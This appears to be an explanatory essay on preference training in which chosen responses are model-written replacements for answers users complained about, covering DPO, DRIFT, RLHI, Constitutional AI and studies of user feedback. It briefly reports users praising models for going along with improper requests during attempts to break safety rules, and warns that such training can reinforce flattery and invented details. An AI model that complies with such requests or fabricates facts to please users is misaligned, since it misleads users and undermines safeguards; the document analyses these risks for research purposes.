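# Preference training where no human ever endorsed the chosen response

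## Preference pairs and where each half comes from

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, collect pairs of responses to the same request with one response in each pair marked as preferred, and adjust the model to favour the preferred kind. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads both responses and picks one. Some newer methods need only a user's complaint about a response. A model then writes a replacement, and the developers train on the two as a pair, marking the replacement as preferred even though nobody has approved it.

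### How training uses a pair

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it builds the response by picking one token after another. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Training therefore uses ratios and logarithms, which measure how much more likely a response has become.

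A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names and describes Rayleigh scattering; the other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and that choice is the only human input in the pair.

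The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. Developers usually assume, following the statisticians Bradley and Terry, that the chance of a person preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

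Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chat model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the chat model on the pairs directly. Each pair incurs a loss, and training minimises the average over the dataset:

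$$\ell(x,y^+,y^-) = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big]\Big), \qquad h(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one pair, $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that normally dates from just before this stage. The fraction measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, and $h$ is its logarithm. At the start the fraction is 1 for every response, so $h$ is 0 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as $h$ for the chosen response rises relative to $h$ for the rejected one.

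The setting β controls how far the model has to move to fit the data. For σ to reach 0.9 on a pair when β = 1, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow ninefold relative to the reference model. When β = 0.1, they must grow by a factor of nine to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion. That is less extreme than it sounds for responses hundreds of tokens long, but it explains why a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model.

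Each training step pushes the log-probability of $y^+$ up and that of $y^-$ down, with a stronger push when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the margin between the two, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 6*.

Neither reward model training nor DPO measures whether a response is good in absolute terms. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the trained model, so a pair of excellent answers can provide the same training signal as a pair of dreadful ones. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in practice, the chosen answer is often just better than the rejected one, and that a model can still learn from well-labelled pairs in which both answers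 are wrong.

### Three judgements about one summary

Suppose a user pastes in a council report about a bridge repair and asks for a three-sentence summary. The model returns a full page, and the user replies, "I said three sentences." Later the developers have a model write a new summary for the same conversation. This one is three sentences long, but it gives a reopening date that appears nowhere in the report. Nobody checks it, and it becomes the chosen half of a preference pair, with the full-page response as the rejected half.

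The user has judged only that the page is bad, probably just because of its length. By pairing the page with the new summary, the developers add the claim that the summary is better. The user never said that and might well dispute it, since somebody who needs to cross the bridge is better off with a long accurate page than with a short summary that has a false date. To judge the summary good, someone would have to check it against the report. Endorsing a response means judging it good, or better than a particular alternative, so the user has not endorsed the summary by complaining about the page.

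DPO works the same way whether or not a human endorsed the chosen response. It favours the three-sentence response over the page-long one, even though the shorter one contains a false date, because the loss applies to whole responses and doesn't include what the user objected to. A single pair doesn't show that the user wanted brevity and that the false date was accidental.

Replacements can also fail to fix the fault the user complained about. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise 1,000 responses that had drawn negative feedback from users in real conversations. With the feedback in front of it, the larger model fixed the fault in 89% of cases and the smaller one in 53%. Without the feedback, the rates were 70% and 26%. The feedback helped, but even with it, about one in nine of the larger model's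 rewrites and nearly half of the smaller model's still had the fault. These figures are rough, because another model did the grading and its verdicts on these conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also cover only the fault in the complaint, so they don't count new errors such as the false reopening date.

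### Who stands behind each half

Preference datasets differ in which of these judgements a person actually made. Four arrangements cover most of them.

| Kind of pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | What stands behind the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | Model-written | Model-written | A person preferred it to the rejected one |
| Model ranking | Model-written | Model-written | A model ranked it higher |
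| Human demonstration | Human-written | Model-written | A person wrote it as a good answer |
| Flag and replacement | Model-written | Model-written; a person flagged it | No judgement by a person |

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, on which Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model responses and a label for the one a person preferred. UltraFeedback is the best-known set of model rankings. GPT-4 scored its responses, four per prompt, each from a different model.

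Human demonstrations are rarer because somebody has to write them. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) presents a dataset of 5,386 pairs, 91% of which set an expert's own answer against a model's. A method called SPIN involves no comparison of answers. It takes existing human-written answers as chosen and the model's own attempts as rejected, on the assumption that the human answer is better. That assumption has become less reliable in some areas. Lambert judges that strong models now write better training answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. A human-written chosen answer is therefore not always the better of the two, although its author did intend it as a good answer.

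Flag-and-replacement pairs reverse SPIN's arrangement by putting the human signal on the rejected side. Early examples include JUICER, which trained a model to correct chatbot replies that users had disliked, and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers to fit written principles. The plainest recent case is *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses conversations between ChatGPT and its users. *DRIFT* keeps the response that dissatisfied the user as the rejected half. For the chosen half, it gives the model in training the whole conversation, including the complaint, with an instruction to improve, and uses whatever the model writes. It then trains the model with DPO and repeats the process. No reward model or other judge screens the replacements. The flag also comes partly from a model, since GPT-4 judged which users sounded dissatisfied, using criteria it had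 derived from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Wang and colleagues argue mathematically that this training improves the model. They assume that, with some positive probability, the replacement is better than the flagged response by a definite margin in true quality, and that learning from such pairs moves the model in a useful direction. In a dataset of human comparisons, the annotators' choices would be evidence for the first assumption, but here it is made without that evidence. The proof sketch also leaves out the pairs in which the replacement is worse, and training on those can offset the improvement.

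Developers can add a judge to choose the response. For example, they could have a reward model trained on many thousands of human comparisons score ten candidate summaries of the council report, then keep the highest-scoring one. This is indirect endorsement, because the reward model generalised from people's preferences about other texts, and none of those people read the council report. Direct endorsement would need a person to look at this particular summary. If the people who made the comparisons tended to like short, confident answers, the summary with the false date may well get the highest score.

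Whether a human or a model judges the pairs matters because they make different kinds of errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than model-made preference data. An annotator who misreads a summary spoils one pair, but a model that cannot spot invented dates misses them in every pair where they occur, and more data will not average the error away.

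Even without a judge, people have some indirect influence on the chosen response. The model that writes the replacement has usually been through preference training of its own, so people's past choices have shaped how it writes. The claim that no human endorsed the chosen response applies only to that response, not to the earlier training of the model that wrote it.

### Why developers train on complaints

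The main attraction of complaints made during conversation is that they are far more common than explicit ratings. Wang and colleagues put the share of users who give explicit ratings at 1–3%, and those who do tend to hold strong views. In WildFeedback, the dataset of 88,920 conversations behind DRIFT, about 12% contain a sign of dissatisfaction and about 5% a sign of satisfaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that in WildChat, the larger collection from which WildFeedback comes, 83% of user messages after the fifth turn are renewed attempts at the same request with some feedback attached. However, that category includes users who add a detail or clarify what they meant, and many of them may have had no complaint about the previous answer.

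Wang and colleagues found only 491 conversations, 0.55% of the total, in which a user went from dissatisfied to satisfied after the model revised its response. Each yields a pair whose chosen response has some human approval, and DRIFT begins with a short round of training on these pairs. The flagged responses outnumber them by more than twenty to one, and a model has to supply the chosen response for every flagged response that lacks an endorsed correction.

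Paying people for preference data is expensive. Lambert's figures for 2026 put a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a model's judgement at less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars, and early batches are often wasted. Writing a good answer is harder than choosing between two, so human-written replacements would presumably cost even more. Duan, Yi and colleagues give a reason unrelated to cost in *Negating Negatives* (2024), where they argue that the answers people prefer are themselves noisy and sometimes harmful.

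A freshly written replacement automatically comes from the model in training or a closely related one, which also tends to make preference training work better. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) even treat chosen responses in general as samples from the reference model, because developers often fine-tune the reference model on them first.

DRIFT's scores are somewhat encouraging. After two rounds on the full set of complaints, a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. An average like that cannot show whether the model also learned to invent reopening dates. Answering that requires working out how the model would behave if it had unlimited pairs and fitted them perfectly, and how much of that behaviour would come from the complaints rather than from the habits of whatever wrote the replacements.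 A related worry is that using the model's own writing as the preferred example might amplify a slight tendency towards, say, flattery or confident detail. Developers also usually run the procedure more than once, with each new model writing the next set of replacements, and the repetition itself might reduce the quality or variety of the model's output.

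## Reading a flag: what a complaint says about the answer that was wanted

The user's reply, "I said three sentences", is an unusually informative flag because it shows the developers what was wrong and, at least for length, roughly how to fix it. A thumbs-down on the same summary could have meant that it was too long, too formal or wrong about the cost, or that the user was annoyed with the council for closing the bridge.

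### What each kind of flag rules out

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the negative feedback users leave in ordinary conversation into four types: rephrased requests, complaints with a correction, complaints without one, and requests for clarification. Thumbs-down clicks and safety labels from annotators bring the number of common flags to six.

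| Flag | Example | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label | An annotator marks advice to double a dose as unsafe | This response, under the annotator's rules | Whether to refuse, answer in part or suggest something else |
| Thumbs-down | A click with no words | This response, for this user | What was wrong with it |
| Rephrased request | The user asks for the summary again in different words | Often this response, as a reading of the request | Whether the response was bad or the first request unclear |
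| Complaint without correction | "That's wrong" | The response as it stands | Where the error is and what would be right |
| Complaint with correction | "I said three sentences" | Any response with the same fault | Everything the user did not mention |
| Request for clarification | "Is that date certain?" | Possibly nothing | Whether the response was wrong, incomplete or fine |

A missing flag is more informative with safety labels than with other kinds of complaint. An annotator reads every response in the batch, so an unflagged response has at least passed a check against written rules. A user who leaves no thumbs-down may have liked the response or may never have finished reading it.

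The most common type of feedback in conversation, the rephrased request, is also one of the hardest to interpret. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models, and found 101 pieces of feedback. There were 37 rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 18 complaints with a correction, 13 complaints without one, and 9 instances of praise.

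In their later work on rewrites, Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how the wording of a complaint affects a model's ability to repair an answer. They had a model plant an error in good answers to hard technical questions, then write three complaints about each: one that only said the answer was wrong, one that only named the problem, and one that explained the fix. With no complaint, the smaller of their two rewriting models repaired 49% of the answers. Saying only that the answer was wrong raised this to 60%, naming the problem to 66%, and explaining the fix to 81%. The larger model's rates ranged from 86% to 96%.

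Real users are rarely as clear as those artificial complaints. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what stops people from giving chatbots useful feedback, often resorted to instructions such as "Improve the flow". Some knew what they wanted but could not phrase it in a way the model would understand.

### The flag rate

For a given prompt, the flag rate $f(y)$ is the probability that people flag response $y$ when they see it. Let $n(y)$ be the probability that a reader believes the response has a fault, and $c(y)$ the probability that a reader who believes this leaves a flag. Then

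$$f(y) = n(y)\,c(y)$$

Suppose 95% of readers notice that the page-long summary is too long, and 40% of those complain. Suppose also that 2% notice the false reopening date in the three-sentence summary, and half of those complain. The long summary then has a flag rate of 38% and the short one 1%, although the false date is the more serious fault. This difference affects training because the flag rate $f(y)$ helps determine the target, the distribution over responses that training on unlimited pairs would move the model towards.

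Users very often seem to miss faults or let them pass. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it found some kind of failure in nearly 63,000. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12%, the user's reaction made the failure visible, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

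Most of the conversations behind the 79% figure contained a single user message, so the user had no later chance to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The labels also come entirely from models, and although two models agreed on 94% of a sample, they could make the same mistakes. A follow-up with newer models found far fewer failures, most of them still invisible, but nobody had replied to the new responses, so the failures had little chance of being visible.

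Knowing where the visible failures occurred is more useful for training. Of the ten most common uses, software development was most strongly associated with them, presumably because code that fails to run is hard to overlook and programmers are quick to object. In creative writing, the typical failure was a plausible response that missed what the user wanted. A dataset of complaints will therefore overrepresent the faults that users can easily check.

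Sometimes users cannot check whether the agent did what they asked. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small customer-service agents each night on a selection of that day's attempts. A separate model accepted or rejected each attempt based on the customer's reactions. The customers were simulated, and they saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they could not tell whether the agent had made the change they asked for. The separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Simulated customers may be more polite than real ones, but real customers could not have seen the database either.

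The other factor, $c(y)$, is small and varies with the situation. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers using an internal coding assistant at Google. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, while a model found negative sentiment in about 7%. Nam and colleagues warn that both signals reflect what the developer perceived. A developer can be frustrated by a correct response or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

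People also stop complaining when they lose hope. One participant in *Feedback by Design* would stop giving feedback to an AI that "gets basic things wrong more than twice". The most common invisible failure in WildChat was the user leaving abruptly without explanation, so some of the worst conversations may produce no flag.

Clicks can be ambiguous too. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a web tool that uses a model to review research papers, with a "resolve" button for comments the user has dealt with. Users resolved 4.9% of all comments but 41% of those they had voted down, which suggests many used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with.

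### Finding complaints in conversations

Developers who want the complaints that users type have to find them first. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied this problem in two collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. People visit the site behind LMSYS-Chat-1M mainly to compare models, whereas WildChat records people using ChatGPT for their own purposes. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, using the same four types of complaint, plus praise.

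Most of the follow-up messages contained feedback, and most of that feedback was negative. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained some, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the counts were 43 of 74 for second messages and 24 of 25 from the fifth onwards. These shares are much higher than the 26.51% of WildChat messages that *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* classed as renewed attempts with feedback, but that percentage is of all messages, including opening requests. The LMSYS sample also consisted of conversations in which earlier annotators had found feedback.

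Liu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o-mini to do the labelling, with worked examples in its instructions. It did fairly well on short excerpts that always ended in feedback, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 69.2%. On whole conversations its precision was 61.1%, so about four in ten of the messages it marked as feedback were something else. Its recall was 35.9%, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the real feedback. By the study's counts, feedback made up about 67% of this test, so marking every message as feedback would have given better precision.

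When GPT-4o-mini had to separate complaints from praise and ordinary messages, 29.9% of the messages it labeled complaints were complaints, and it found 58.2% of the real ones. These exact figures are uncertain because the two tests seem to count messages differently, with feedback the majority in one and a minority in the other. GPT-4o-mini is also old and small by now, and newer models presumably do better. But some mistakes are easy for any model to make. Nam and colleagues found that theirs kept mistaking pasted error messages for anger, and they had to remove the logs and run it again.

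If the developers miss a complaint, they lose one training pair. Flagging a complaint where there was none is worse, because it trains the model to avoid a response that nobody objected to.

Praise comes closer to endorsement, but a developer who trains on it without checking the request may still reward the model for complying when it should have refused. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts that had led to praise with 1,000 random ones from each collection. The praised prompts were slightly more toxic in both. In LMSYS they were also much worse written, scoring 0.18 against 0.31 on an automatic measure of prompt quality. When the researchers read them, they found many users congratulating the model for going along with an improper request, often as part of an attempt to break its safety rules. In WildChat, the praised prompts scored slightly above average on quality.

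The mirror-image problem is minor for complaints, which were mostly about poor answers. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group and were about as common before complaints as before other messages.

### Does the content of a complaint help?

A complaint marks a response as a failure, and it may also show how to do better. To test whether complaints help in this second way, Liu and colleagues took from each collection 1,000 exchanges in which their detector had found a complaint. GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements for each response, one using only the original request and one also using the failed response and the complaint. A reward model then scored the replacements.

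On LMSYS, the replacement written with the complaint won 48% of the comparisons when the reward model's input included the complaint and 19% when it did not. On WildChat, the corresponding figures were 44% and 9%.

The 19% is less damning than it looks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A judge who sees only the first message has no reason to prefer a vegan recipe and might mark it down for having no cheese. The 48% is harder to excuse, because there the reward model was given the user's complaint and still slightly preferred the replacement written without it.

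Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges. From their technical answers with planted errors, they selected the cases in which only the rewrite guided by the complaint had removed the error. When the larger model had written both versions, a strong judge model preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. This is good evidence that judges overlook important corrections. However, their judge did not see the complaint, so the finding applies more directly to the 19% than to the 48%. Errors in detecting complaints could explain part of the rest, because if many of the supposed complaints were really new requests, trying to satisfy them would make the rewrite worse.

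Liu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 replacements of each kind. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 of the longer and harder requests in WildBench.

| Replacements used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.01 |
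| LMSYS, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.65 | 48.97 |
| LMSYS, with the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.47 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| WildChat, with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint improved the MT-Bench score in three of the four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. It lowered the WildBench score in all four, and Vicuna ended with a lower score than it started with. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. This explanation fits the pasta example, since training on the vegan recipe as an answer to the original request teaches the model to leave out the cheese for everyone.

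These results apply only loosely to flag-and-replacement pairs. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than the models that wrote the original responses, so much of the improvement came from imitating it. Mistral's WildBench score rose from −19 to 49 without any use of the complaints' content, and replacements for randomly chosen LMSYS responses worked just as well. The models also learned by copying the replacements directly, and the rejected responses were never used in training. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, in which a model rewrote its own responses and trained on the pairs with DPO, reports a more favourable result for rewrites guided by feedback.

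### What users think and do not write

If complaints are vague and incomplete, a developer could have a model work out what the user really thought. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the data to test this in *ThoughtTrace*. They paid 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 models about everyday tasks they chose themselves. During the chats, participants privately noted why they had sent a message or what they thought of a reply. They recorded 10,174 thoughts across 2,155 conversations.

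About 72% of the reactions to replies were plain approval, and roughly 24% expressed dissatisfaction. The most common complaint, at 11.9% of all reactions, was about what the reply contained or left out. Another 6.4% were complaints about the presentation, and 6.1% were complaints that the reply covered too much or too little.

Users told the model very little about their reactions to its replies. Jin and colleagues had another model grade how much of a reaction the user's message conveyed, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage), and the average was 2.00. Most users carried on with the task in their next message, whatever they had thought of the reply.

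Models were also poor at inferring the thoughts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read the conversation, including the user's next message if there was one, and guessed the user's reaction. Their guesses averaged 2.54 on a similar five-point scale for matching the user's own note, where 3 means the guess captured part of the thought but missed its core. They did slightly better, at 2.93, when guessing why a user had sent a message.

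The models both underestimated and overestimated users' satisfaction. One user asked for a quick meal before the gym, received a recipe, and replied that they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 classified this user as partly dissatisfied, but the user had privately noted that the reply was very good and had liked the nutritional figures. Another user asked for a three-day workout plan and got pages of extra advice on nutrition and recovery. This user was annoyed but went on to ask for a diet plan, and Gemini classified them as satisfied. A developer relying on these classifications would have rejected the response that the first user liked and kept the one that annoyed the second.

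The thoughts are also an imperfect standard. Jin and colleagues point out that people may form sharper opinions if they know they will have to write down their reactions.

They then tested whether the thoughts make better training data than the messages. For the first dataset, they took 1,000 responses that had drawn a dissatisfied private reaction and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one to address it. For the second, GPT-5.4 searched the same conversations for follow-up messages that showed dissatisfaction. This gave them 450 responses to rewrite using those messages. The third contained 1,000 rewrites of WildChat responses, also guided by follow-up messages. They paired each rewrite with the original response and trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on each dataset with DPO.

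On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests with GPT-4o as the judge, the untrained model had a style-adjusted win rate of 22.5%. Training on the WildChat pairs raised it to 41.5%, the 450 message-guided pairs to 43.6%, and the 1,000 thought-guided pairs to 48.1%.

The thought-guided set was more than twice as large as the other set and covered different responses, so the richer content of the thoughts may not explain the last 4.5 points. A fair test would have used the same responses in both sets. There is also no set of rewrites made from scratch, without any feedback. GPT-5.4 is far stronger than the 4-billion-parameter model that learned from it, so most of the rise from 22.5% could have come from imitation, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

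If the 450 message-based complaints were mostly genuine, the sizes of the two sets imply that users voiced less than half of the dissatisfaction they recorded privately. That gives a rough idea of $c(y)$ among paid participants who had been thinking about their reactions, but ordinary users may well voice less.

### Choosing and recording flags

Developers have enough complaints to discard the doubtful ones. Complaints that name a fault are worth keeping, with or without a correction, and so are safety labels that record which rule the response broke. A bare "that's wrong" is worth keeping if someone can confirm the error. A rephrased request counts against the response only if the user wanted the same thing both times. Requests for clarification are better left out, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues regard them as a sign that the response was heading in the right direction. Developers should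 also drop complaints about justified refusals, even if there are few of them.

Kongsilp's experiments support leaving out unclear reactions. In a simulated shop, one version of the system that read users' reactions counted users politely giving up as success, and three of the five models trained on its judgments collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models trained with it stayed close to the best achievable performance for two weeks, but their performance had declined by day 60 because so few examples passed the filter. Kongsilp was selecting successes to imitate, but the same check would help in selecting failures to reject.

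Filtering complaints won't reveal faults that users never noticed. To find those, developers need to check a random sample of responses that nobody flagged, for instance by comparing every date in a hundred summaries with the original reports.

Disagreement between users is a separate problem, because $f(y)$ is an average over people who want different things. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used a model to summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 36.0% favoured concise responses and 49.9% expansive ones. If both groups complain about responses that don't suit them, some training pairs will favour concise responses and others expansive ones. The net effect depends on which group complains more, and that may not be the larger group.

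One remedy is to train a general model only on complaints that would apply to anyone making the same request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints this way. It put 47.9% of them in that category, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of its decisions in a sample. For the remaining complaints, the developer can write the user's wish into the prompt. If "make it vegan" is added to the request, the original pasta recipe can fairly be used as the rejected response, and the model no longer learns from the pair to give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

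Much of this is possible only if the developers stored the right information when the flag arrived:

- the whole conversation up to the flag, the response itself and the version of the model that wrote it
- the user's exact words, or the fact that there were none
- whether a person or a model decided that this was a complaint, and how confident the model was
- an anonymous identifier for the user, so that one persistent complainer does not look like fifty people
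- whether the user was in a position to check the answer, for example by running the code
- how many people saw the response, or others like it, without complaining

Developers can easily lose the last of these, because a dataset of complaints normally leaves out the conversations in which nobody complained. Without it they cannot estimate $f(y)$, since three complaints from ten readers look the same as three from ten thousand.

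## Writing the replacement response

The complaint about the page-long summary gives the developers the rejected response in a preference pair. To get the chosen one, they can have the model try again, give it a written principle or the user's complaint to work from, train a separate corrector, or use a stronger model. These methods differ in how much human information gets into the new text.

| Method | What the writing model receives | Human information that reaches the text |
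|---|---|---|
| Sampling again | The original request | None from the flag |
| Written principle | The request, a first response and a general rule | The rule, whose authors never saw this request |
| Rewriting with the complaint | The request, the flagged response and the complaint | Whatever the user wrote about this response |
| Trained corrector | The same, after training on earlier corrections | The complaint, plus whatever people contributed to the earlier corrections |
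| Stronger model | Any of the above | The same, plus the human feedback that shaped the stronger model |

### Sampling again

The easiest replacement to produce is another response to the same request, written without the first response or the complaint in the prompt. Suppose the model answers nine in ten requests for a three-sentence summary with a full page. Nine in ten replacements will also be a full page, and pairing one with another full-page response gives almost no information about length. In the remaining tenth of pairs, the chosen response is short and the rejected one is long. Few pairs favor the longer response, because people who asked for three sentences rarely complain about getting them. With enough pairs, the model should learn to be brief, but only because people's complaints made the long responses the rejected ones.

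Developers can speed this up by sampling many responses and having a judge choose among them. One method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* samples 64 responses to each request and pairs the one a reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest. This method doesn't need users to complain about a response. The human information comes from the preferences the reward model has learned and from a summary of the user's earlier messages, which guides both how responses are written and how they are scored.

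### Sampling under a written principle

A developer who knows that models invent dates could add a rule that every date in a summary must appear in the source. The user who complained about length never mentioned the reopening date, so the rule might catch an error that the complaint didn't mention.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used written rules to train Anthropic's models to be harmless. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that tend to draw harmful answers. The model answered, critiqued its answer using one of the rules, and revised the answer based on the critique. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model to reproduce the revisions. This stage used no preference pairs, so the first answers served only as drafts for the revisions.

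In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a model chose between them using the principles. The researchers mixed these harmlessness choices with human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that reward model for reinforcement learning. The assistant they started from had also learned from human feedback, and crowdworkers compared the finished models.

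No person labelled any output as harmful. Bai and colleagues describe the list of principles as the only human oversight of this part of the training. One of their aims was to save time, since developers who change the objective can rewrite a principle instead of collecting new labels.

A principle covers every response, including those that no user would have flagged, but the people who wrote it have not seen the response being revised. Here, the model applies the principle. If the model cannot detect that the reopening date is missing from the council report, its critique will not mention the date, and the revision will probably omit it too.

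Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution. The version announced in January 2026 replaces a list of standalone principles with a long explanation of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. Claude models also use it to generate synthetic training data, including responses in line with those values and rankings of possible responses. A model can therefore both write and rank the candidates, guided by the same human-written document. Anthropic asked earlier Claude models for comments while drafting the constitution, so the models may also have had some influence on its content.

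### Rewriting with the complaint

DRIFT puts the user's complaint in the prompt and trains on whatever the model writes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a more elaborate version of this approach, called RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction), and tests how much the complaint contributes.

The researchers took conversations from WildChat. They kept users with 3 to 100 conversations and had a model select those who gave meaningful feedback, which left 1,268 people. They then replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they intended to train. This weakens the human signal even on the rejected side, because the users had complained about ChatGPT's responses and never saw the Llama responses that were used as the rejected ones. If ChatGPT wrote a page and Llama wrote four sentences, a complaint of "too long" may no longer apply.

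The researchers gave the same Llama model the conversation, its own response and the user's follow-up message, and told it to revise the response. They also told it not to make the response much longer unless the user had asked for that, to stay within safety guidelines even if the user suggested otherwise, and not to mention the feedback. These instructions reflect the developers' preferences and affect every replacement, regardless of who complained or why.

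The researchers also had a model summarise each user's past messages in up to five points about how that person likes responses to be written. During DPO training, they added this summary, which they call a persona, to the prompt for both the model being trained and the reference model. A pair from somebody who likes short responses should then teach the model to be brief with people who have similar personas, and have less effect on how it answers everyone else.

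Before training, the researchers screened the pairs with a reward model, Athene-RM-8B. They discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original response. They also required the rejected response to be fairly long and to reach a minimum score. Finally, they excluded pairs with a large gap between the two scores because they regarded it as a sign of an unclear prompt.

For the main test, UserEval, they set aside the last five conversations of each of 100 users. The trained model answered each message, and OpenAI's o3 compared the answer with ChatGPT's original one, judging as that user might. They also ran two standard benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares the model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

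| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UserEval | UserEval, persona in the prompt | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 31.3 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Trained on rewrites from scratch | 46.3 | 47.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites using the complaint | 52.0 | 54.9 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Rewrites from scratch produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained on UserEval, and the complaints added the other 5.7. The complaints raised the win rate from 47.2% to 57.0% on opening requests, but only from 45.9% to 49.9% on later messages. The larger gain on opening requests suggests that the model learned to anticipate some of what users would otherwise have had to ask for. On the standard benchmarks, the complaints added only about a point.

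The filter appears to have mattered more than the complaints. The researchers report that training on unfiltered rewrites raised scores by 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the average of the standard benchmarks, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 after filtering. Their main results imply slightly different gains for the filtered version, 19.5 and 22.1, but filtering made a large difference by either set of figures. Rewrites from scratch, which presumably went through the same filter, did far better than unfiltered rewrites that used the complaint. Much of the useful human signal in RLHI may therefore come from preferences the reward model learned elsewhere. But the filter also removed poor prompts, so better replacements don't account for all of the improvement from filtering.

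### Why the complaint helped here

Liu and colleagues found that using the content of complaints lowered WildBench scores in all four of their comparisons. RLHI differs from their experiments in several ways that could explain the better result:

- **The writer.** In RLHI, Llama wrote its own replacements. A fresh attempt by the same model has less to teach it than one by GPT-4o-mini, which leaves more for the complaint to add.
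- **The prompt.** The persona in RLHI gives the model a way to connect a wish with the person who had it, instead of learning it as a rule for everybody.
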